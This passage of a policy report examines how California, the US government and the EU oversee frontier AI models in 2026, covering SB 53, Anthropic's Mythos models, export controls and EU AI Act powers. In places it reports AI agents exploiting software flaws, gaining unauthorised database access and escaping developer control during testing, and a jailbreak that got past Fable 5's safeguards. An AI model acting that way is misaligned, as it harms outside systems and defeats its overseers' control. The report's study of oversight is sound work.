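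Penalties for false statements have a different limit, because saying nothing about a risk is often not a false statement. The fines are also small. Suppose that reporting a bad result would cost a company C, perhaps because it would have to delay a release. If it hides the result, it faces a fine F with probability q. The fine alone gives it a reason to report only if

q × F > C.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a company with an even chance of being caught faces an expected fine of at most $500,000. An audit could raise the chance of detection to nearly 100%, but the expected fine would still be at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company in the "large" category. Several violations would multiply the fine, and a scandal could cost far more than any fine. Even so, audits and fines of this size will probably work better against carelessness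 than against a company with a strong commercial reason to hide something.

### The first year

Early in 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official system for reporting under SB 53 and was giving companies contact details to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq. In February, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said it was too soon to judge it. He also said audits, which had been part of SB 1047, could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

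The public still cannot judge how well incident reporting works. Developers' reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the office won't publish its first annual summary until 2027. Johnson (2025) noted on the news site CalMatters that the summary will be anonymised, so readers won't learn which models caused the incidents.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed SB 53 in November 2026. They wrote that hypothetical risks had become documented ones over the year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They defended the law as a critical first step but concluded that California still had to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and needed a stronger system for evaluating models. The state also had to make basic choices about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should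 be and which incident reports to examine first.

Several people who worked on this review were close to its subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had helped lead the group that proposed "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen has moved to the Office of Emergency Services. Their call for more incident information is more persuasive because they had little incentive to find fault with the approach.

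On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two claims Attorney General Rob Bonta brought. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, he accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about the safety of its testing, among other things. He also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a community. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

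The suit tests whether the law can punish misleading safety claims. It shows that a state can bring such a case, but Bonta filed it four months after the attack. He is seeking $2,500 per violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more, and he is asking for court orders to change how it operates. If he wins those orders, California will have used general business law to restrict a frontier developer.

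According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders. A regulator trying to prevent the next incident would want to know about such events as they happen, but SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control that hurts nobody only if it involves the kind of deception the law describes. More than ten months after California's transparency law took effect, Bonta also argued that the full extent of OpenAI's violations and of the future risk remained unknown because the company had not been transparent.

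Two days later, Newsom published recommendations from a new group of experts. The first was for the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The group also wanted wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment. In making these proposals, it accepted much of the criticism that SB 53 gave developers too much choice. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, noted that none was yet law and that the legislature would return on 7 December.

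## April to September 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, a danger its developer announced first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic voluntarily announced a dangerous ability in a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview. SB 53 does not require developers to announce such discoveries when they make them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security if such abilities spread, and it did not plan to release the model generally.

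Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

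Anthropic had restricted its model without a government order. Officials elsewhere still had to decide how much to believe the warning, and most could not test the model.

### The evidence Anthropic published

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The paper also measured how well the model could write exploits, programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. A follow-up in May, *Measuring LLMs'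 ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), named this ability as one of the main reasons for the model's limited release.

Outsiders could check very little of this. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the documents describing the flaws. A hash shows only that some document exists until Anthropic releases the document itself, which it promised to do within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the document has not changed since April.

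Anthropic also hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases. Anthropic used this result to estimate that the model had probably found more than a thousand further critical flaws. The estimate is sound only if the 198 reports resemble the rest, and it relies on reviewers whom Anthropic chose and paid.

The company published plenty of other material, including a model card describing the model's tests and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the card ran to 244 pages and was Anthropic's first for a model it was not selling. The card is still the developer's own account, despite its length.

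### What the British test confirmed

Anthropic gave AISI early access under a voluntary arrangement. AISI could compare the model directly with earlier ones because it had run the same hacking tests since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in *That Mythos moment*.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete such exercises before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared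 with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The three complete takeovers are weaker evidence of an advance than they seem. Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts and never finished. Suppose the two models were equally good and three of their 20 attempts happened to succeed. The probability that all three would belong to Mythos Preview is

(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) ≈ 0.11.

Luck alone would therefore produce such a difference in takeovers about one time in nine. The average number of steps is better evidence because it uses all 20 attempts, and the shorter exercises also show a difference in the same direction.

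A second test in May removed most of the doubt. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. By the same calculation, there is about a 0.5% chance that all six successes would go to the better-scoring model by luck. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

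Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies this stronger version as the one Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. AISI's first results therefore understated the capabilities of the model the partners already had. An evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill needs to know which version it is testing and whether anyone else has a more capable one.

### What it left open

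AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often use. AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack, and did not penalize it for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that the model could at least take over small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

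Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, read this as a sign that the question was still open. That is fair for a bank with a good security team. But a model that can take over weakly defended networks without help is dangerous enough to justify precautions, even if it can't take over well-defended ones.

AISI's published tests also did not cover the thousands of undisclosed flaws, the most alarming part of Anthropic's announcement. The public evidence on these flaws is mixed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

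Epoch was less sure that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

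The outside evidence therefore supports Anthropic's warning about exploits well and its claims about finding flaws less well. Exploits probably matter more in deciding whether to restrict a model, because an attacker who knows about a flaw still has to build a working attack.

### Brussels asks for access

By early May, the European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access to Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for access. Anthropic also declined to attend a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the EU's AI Office, told the hearing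 that her office's analysis had found significant capabilities in the model. The office did that analysis without being able to test the model.

OpenAI offered the Commission its hacking model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, and Regnier said a similar offer would be the ideal outcome of the Commission's talks with Anthropic. The offer helped OpenAI present itself as the more cooperative company. It could also help Europeans defend their systems, but the Commission would learn little about whether Anthropic's warning was true by testing an OpenAI model.

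In late May, after 30 members of the European Parliament had called for access to Mythos, Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. ENISA would therefore be one of Anthropic's chosen partners, but the AI Office, which was about to gain legal powers over the company, would not.

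The two sides then negotiated for more than three months. Part of the delay was justified because the EU first had to show that it could keep a dangerous model secure. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández quotes a source close to the talks who said the priority was a framework for secure access. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds that the sides disagreed over the type and scope of access, and that White House restrictions on foreign use of Anthropic's models also complicated the talks.

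On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By contrast, ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so outsiders could not tell how much ENISA's tests might reveal.

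By then Anthropic had produced a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. One unnamed source cited by Business Standard said AISI did not get it either. If so, AISI could not check the latest model, five months after it had checked the first warning. The US restrictions make it hard to tell how far this was Anthropic's choice.

In the meantime, European officials used tests run by others. A July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI, in a Council of the EU document, cites AISI's research on how quickly models' hacking abilities are growing. A government without its own access to a model can learn from published results, but only about the questions the evaluator chose to study.

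### Washington signs more agreements

CAISI, the American institute, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

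MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Voluntary terms can therefore shift with a change in either the government or the company.

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that CAISI's work might be rigorous but was not independent of industry. The institute depended on the companies' agreement and described itself as their "primary point of contact" in government. She also thought its focus on national security was too narrow. That focus suited Mythos Preview, but the agreements gave CAISI no way to act on a bad result.

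### What each could have compelled in May

| Body | What it had obtained | What it could compel in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Early access to Mythos Preview | Nothing |
| CAISI (United States) | Testing agreements with five developers | Nothing |
| European Commission | Meetings with Anthropic; an offer from OpenAI | Nothing until 2 August |
| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Not public | Incident reports and periodic summaries of risks from internal use |

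The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could engage with companies only informally. From that date it had all three powers and could also impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

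In May, Regnier said the Commission would use the new powers to get Mythos "if needed". ENISA got access five weeks after those powers began, but the Commission has not said whether they made a difference. The timing doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers began and OpenAI had also offered a model in May. Companies may cooperate early because they know they could soon be compelled to, or because they want customers and goodwill.

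The US government had other laws to draw on, and in June it used export controls to cut off access to Mythos 5.

### Who gains from the warning, and who is protected first

Sceptics doubted Anthropic's motives, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how good it is. Project Glasswing introduced the model to some of the world's largest technology companies, and participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out.

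A good answer to the charge that Anthropic invented the danger is that AISI, an outside body, tested the model and found a real advance. Willison (2026) thought AISI's analysis backed up Anthropic's claims. Anthropic also gave up the sales it could have made through a general release. The tests do not show that the company acted selflessly, and AISI had not tried to judge that. But a regulator that can test the claim does not need to settle the company's motives, since a warning can be true even if the company profits from it.

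The test does not address Hatheway's objection that the public was relying on "the discretion of a small number of executives". heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that early access went mainly to US partners, including government agencies, companies and several banks. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

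The rule is sensible and helps people far beyond the partners. When the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. But an organisation outside the programme gets no such help with software it wrote for itself. Willison cites the writer Drew Breunig, who noted that AISI's results kept improving as it spent more on computing. If that holds, defenders have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them, so free use of the best model is a large advantage. Anthropic decided who received it, but suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company was still vetting the organisations that could use its latest Mythos model. It sold the same underlying model more widely as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work.

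One developer's restraint also helps only until others have comparable models. In June Anthropic expected many competitors to have them within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for hacking. By then, five months after Anthropic's first warning, ENISA had only just begun to test a Mythos model.

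## June to September 2026: the US government halts and vets models without a dedicated statute

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and by midnight Anthropic had switched both off for every customer. The department used export law because Congress has never given officials a power designed to stop a dangerous AI model. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of new models.

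### A voluntary review, signed on 2 June

An earlier draft of Trump's order was stricter. According to accounts leaked in May and summarised in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, developers might have to hand over new models 90 days before release. Some companies wanted 14 days. A group of Republican politicians wanted the government to approve potentially dangerous systems. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had invited leading AI executives to the signing before abruptly postponing it in late May.

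Trump signed a nearly identical text, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable changes: the order set a maximum of 30 days instead of 90 and gave the commerce secretary a role in the consultations.

McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to build the review's classified tests of models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, who use their early access to protect critical infrastructure. Because the tests concern hacking, a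 model dangerous only because it could help with biological weapons would apparently fall outside the review.

Developers may refuse to take part. The law firm Alston & Bird points out in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) that Trump expressly disclaimed any authority to require a licence or permit for developing or distributing a model. He had little choice without Congress. De Mooy explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026) that a president cannot create new duties for companies by executive order unless an existing law allows it. President Biden had invoked the Defense Production Act, but Trump did not.

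### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a technique that unlocks a wide range of the abilities a developer has tried to block.

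Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic, who said that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. Fortune also cites Politico's report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. *In 24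 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, from The Executive Brief, a summary site and a weaker source, gives a version of the officials' account in which the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and Amodei asked for more time and information. The whole dispute took place in the three days after the launch.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. As quoted by News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), it required a licence before Anthropic could transfer either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain what the danger was. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed,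 and that the requirement would last until the department changed or withdrew it.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out all users. It said the same day that the flaws shown in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

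Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the single exploit. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration itself showed nothing new, but weaker evidence that Fable 5 was safe, because Anthropic ran it and the underlying model was much better at hacking than the models that matched it on these few flaws. An attacker with more time might have got more out of the same bypass. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those stronger abilities, but outsiders could not check this without the full report.

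On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had assessed "diversion risks", the chance that a model would reach the wrong users, and that Lutnick now considered the safeguards appropriate. The more dangerous model therefore came back first, which makes sense because the government knew who would be using it. The decision also suggests that these users need not have lost access. Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, but the order also cut off Mythos 5 for companies that were using it to repair their own software.

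The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the government's description of what Anthropic agreed to do: look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own account is more specific. The company promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its engineers on hand during the tests. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, provide computing for joint research, and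 help write a voluntary industry standard.

The government had thus used restrictions on a model to obtain promises of information and access that it had no statutory power to demand. Anthropic may also find the promises hard to abandon, since Noqta (2026), a Tunisian site, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company did not keep its commitments.

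### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Export Administration Regulations, which rest on a 2018 statute, let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department usually does this through published rules, but it can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has often used such letters to block sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) says the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

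One of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited allows the government to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this an odd basis for restricting people of every foreign nationality, especially as Lutnick named no military-intelligence use. An unconfirmed report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos would help explain the choice, but Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company.

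The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. In Members of Congress' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had first consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they understood the statute to require. They also asked what evidence it had, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order withdrawn. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, partly answered them at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to.

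A more basic legal problem is that it is unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad sends Fable 5 a question, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only an answer leaves. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if the company releases the technology to that person. The department said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that the existing law did not clearly cover it.

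The government could argue that access to a model's answers is enough to copy some of its abilities. In a process called distillation, a rival collects a very large number of answers and trains its own model on them. The counterargument in Harvard Law Review is that the deemed-export rule exempts the version of ordinary software that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

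Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that a model's instructions for building a hacking tool might themselves qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled product. This would justify controls on dangerous answers. But Lutnick restricted the entire model, including harmless tasks such as help with recipes and tax returns, so he would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

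No judge has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a US customer, sued in federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Spencer Fane, its lawyers' firm, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case once access returned. An order that lasts less than three weeks is likely to end before a court can decide whether it was lawful. The department would take a greater legal risk by trying to keep a model off the market for a year.

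Export law is also a poor tool for this purpose, even where it applies. The order let Anthropic keep serving Americans, although an American criminal could have used the same bypass. It stopped the models completely only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A developer that verified nationality could have kept a dangerous model online for more than 300 million Americans. Within Anthropic, the order denied access to foreign researchers who might have been needed to fix the weakness, but American staff could keep using the model. The regulations exempt widely published software, so they probably do not cover a model whose weights are already public.

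### GPT-5.6 and the pressure to volunteer

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. The White House had asked it to limit the release because of the model's abilities. The restriction lasted two weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but said he disliked the government "picking the customers", CNA reported. OpenAI also said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*.

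OpenAI agreed without a public order like Anthropic's, but only two weeks after the government had shut down its rival's best models. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they did not follow the process in Trump's June order. A developer that declines the voluntary review breaks no law, but it now has reason to fear an export order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this a licensing regime.

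The pressure has not produced clear rules. De Mooy points out that the GPT-5.6 case left open when the review period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out. She counts roughly 100 organisations with early access to frontier models and finds no published criteria for choosing them. A security company left off the list cannot find out why, and its competitors may be using a much better model.

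The White House also kept its August framework for these reviews secret. According to De Mooy, CAISI stopped publishing its assessments days after Trump signed the June order, reportedly on the administration's instructions. The table compares what was publicly known about the export order and the review.

| | Export order of 12 June | Review under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The department's view of the risk; no published criteria | A classified level of hacking ability |
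| Time limit | None | Up to 30 days; no published rule on extensions |
| Who can use the model meanwhile | At first no foreign person without a licence; later, listed organisations for Mythos 5 | Trusted partners; no published criteria for choosing them |
| Reasons given to the developer | Nothing specific in the letter | No published duty to give any |
| Way out | Apply for a licence or persuade the department to withdraw the order | No published appeal; a developer may legally refuse to take part |

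### How much speed and secrecy can excuse

There is a serious case for acting as the government did in June. The main reason, which Hoefer (2026) gives in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking*, is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. If Amazon's technique had unlocked the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, hundreds of millions of users could have tried it that weekend. A public consultation would have taken months and shown attackers where to look. Some details should also stay secret permanently, including working jailbreaks and the government's tests, since a developer who had seen a test could train a model to pass it.

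De Mooy accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable and that officials should classify some of the technical detail. But she notes that for decades export rules have combined secret methods with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key. A developer could look up the threshold and know whether it needed a licence.

The need for secrecy also doesn't explain why officials told Anthropic so little. The company says it had received only verbal evidence when it shut the models down. Officials could have sent a written account of the bypass to the people who had to fix it without helping attackers, and this might have shortened the shutdown. Frances Kelsey also had incomplete evidence about thalidomide, but she told the manufacturer which data were missing.

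Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can judge whether the halt was right. Hoefer distinguishes two possible standards. Officials could restrict a model only if it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools, or they could restrict any model that has a sufficiently dangerous ability. Anthropic's comparison with other models would probably have ruled out the restriction under the narrower standard. The comparison would be irrelevant under the broader one, but the government would have had to explain why it left comparable models alone. Lutnick never said publicly which standard he had used.

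Kessler told the House that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and he named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but no other public source confirms CAISI's view. If Anthropic's report is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the government had judged inadequate on 12 June.

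The silence also encouraged suspicion of a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company. This does not show that Lutnick acted out of hostility, and his department lifted the order quickly once Anthropic had made changes. But the government could not answer the accusation by pointing to a published standard that it applied to every developer. Amodei had called days earlier for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism, and Anthropic repeated on 12 June that it supported such a power under a fair and transparent law.

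De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. This resembles the 60-day limit under which thalidomide nearly reached the US market. The rule would be safer if the review period paused whenever a developer had not supplied the evidence officials needed. An emergency order could still take effect within minutes, provided it expired unless officials justified it in writing within days.

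Trump instead chose another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Companies can leave a voluntary accord, so the government's strongest power over a developer still came from the export law it had used in June.

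## From August 2026: the EU's powers to question developers, test models and restrict them

On 2 August 2026, about a month after the US lifted its export controls on Fable 5, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The Act sets out when the Commission, acting through its AI Office, may question a developer, test a model or restrict one.

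To see how the steps fit together, suppose an American company starts training a model called Larch on 1 February 2027 and plans to release it in Europe on 31 May. On 3 May the company's own tests suggest that Larch can break into well-defended networks, much as OpenAI's tests did for Astra. The Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies before release, but this example assumes for now that it does.

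### Notice during training

The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was well above it in 2024.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will. Larch's developer knows by the time training starts, so its notice is due no later than mid-February, three and a half months before the planned release. SB 53 gives officials no such warning. However, the notice only has to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, so it need not describe the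 model's dangers.

The developer may argue that Larch is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject this. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, using criteria such as the model's measured capabilities, number of users and access to tools. This partly answers Governor Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 would have missed small but dangerous models. A developer that disagrees with a designation has to wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

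Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have more time to comply, until August 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's site.

### What the developer has to do

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the duties for models with systemic risk. Larch's developer must test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release and use, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. It also has to report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 55 does not turn that phrase into a number of days.

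As of 3 May, no incident has occurred. Article 55 requires the developer to deal with the danger it has found, but does not itself require it to send the test result to the AI Office. The Office can ask for the result and for the developer's model report, which the EU's code of practice calls for and which covers an individual model.

The code is voluntary. A developer may rely on it to show that it meets the duties in Article 55, or else must show that its own methods are adequate. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta had not when Lawfare examined the powers in May. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that other developers should expect more requests for information. This rewards cooperation, but it could also draw the Commission's attention away from a signatory with a dangerous model.

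### Alerts and questions

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed in June 2026, can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert, even if the developer has not reported a problem. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It must give its reasons and the relevant facts. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* adds that at least a simple majority of the members, 31 of the 60, must agree.

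Suspicion is a suitably low standard for an emerging risk, but the experts have to hear about the danger first. OpenAI announced its finding on Astra, so a panel could have acted on it the same day. If Larch's developer says nothing, the panel may have no reason to suspect anything until release.

The Commission can then demand documents and answers under *Article 91* of the AI Act. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. When the Commission asks for its own purposes, the information must be necessary to check whether the developer is complying with the Act. This limit is weak in practice, because the developer must assess systemic risks and its test results are the obvious evidence of whether it did. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

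### Testing the model

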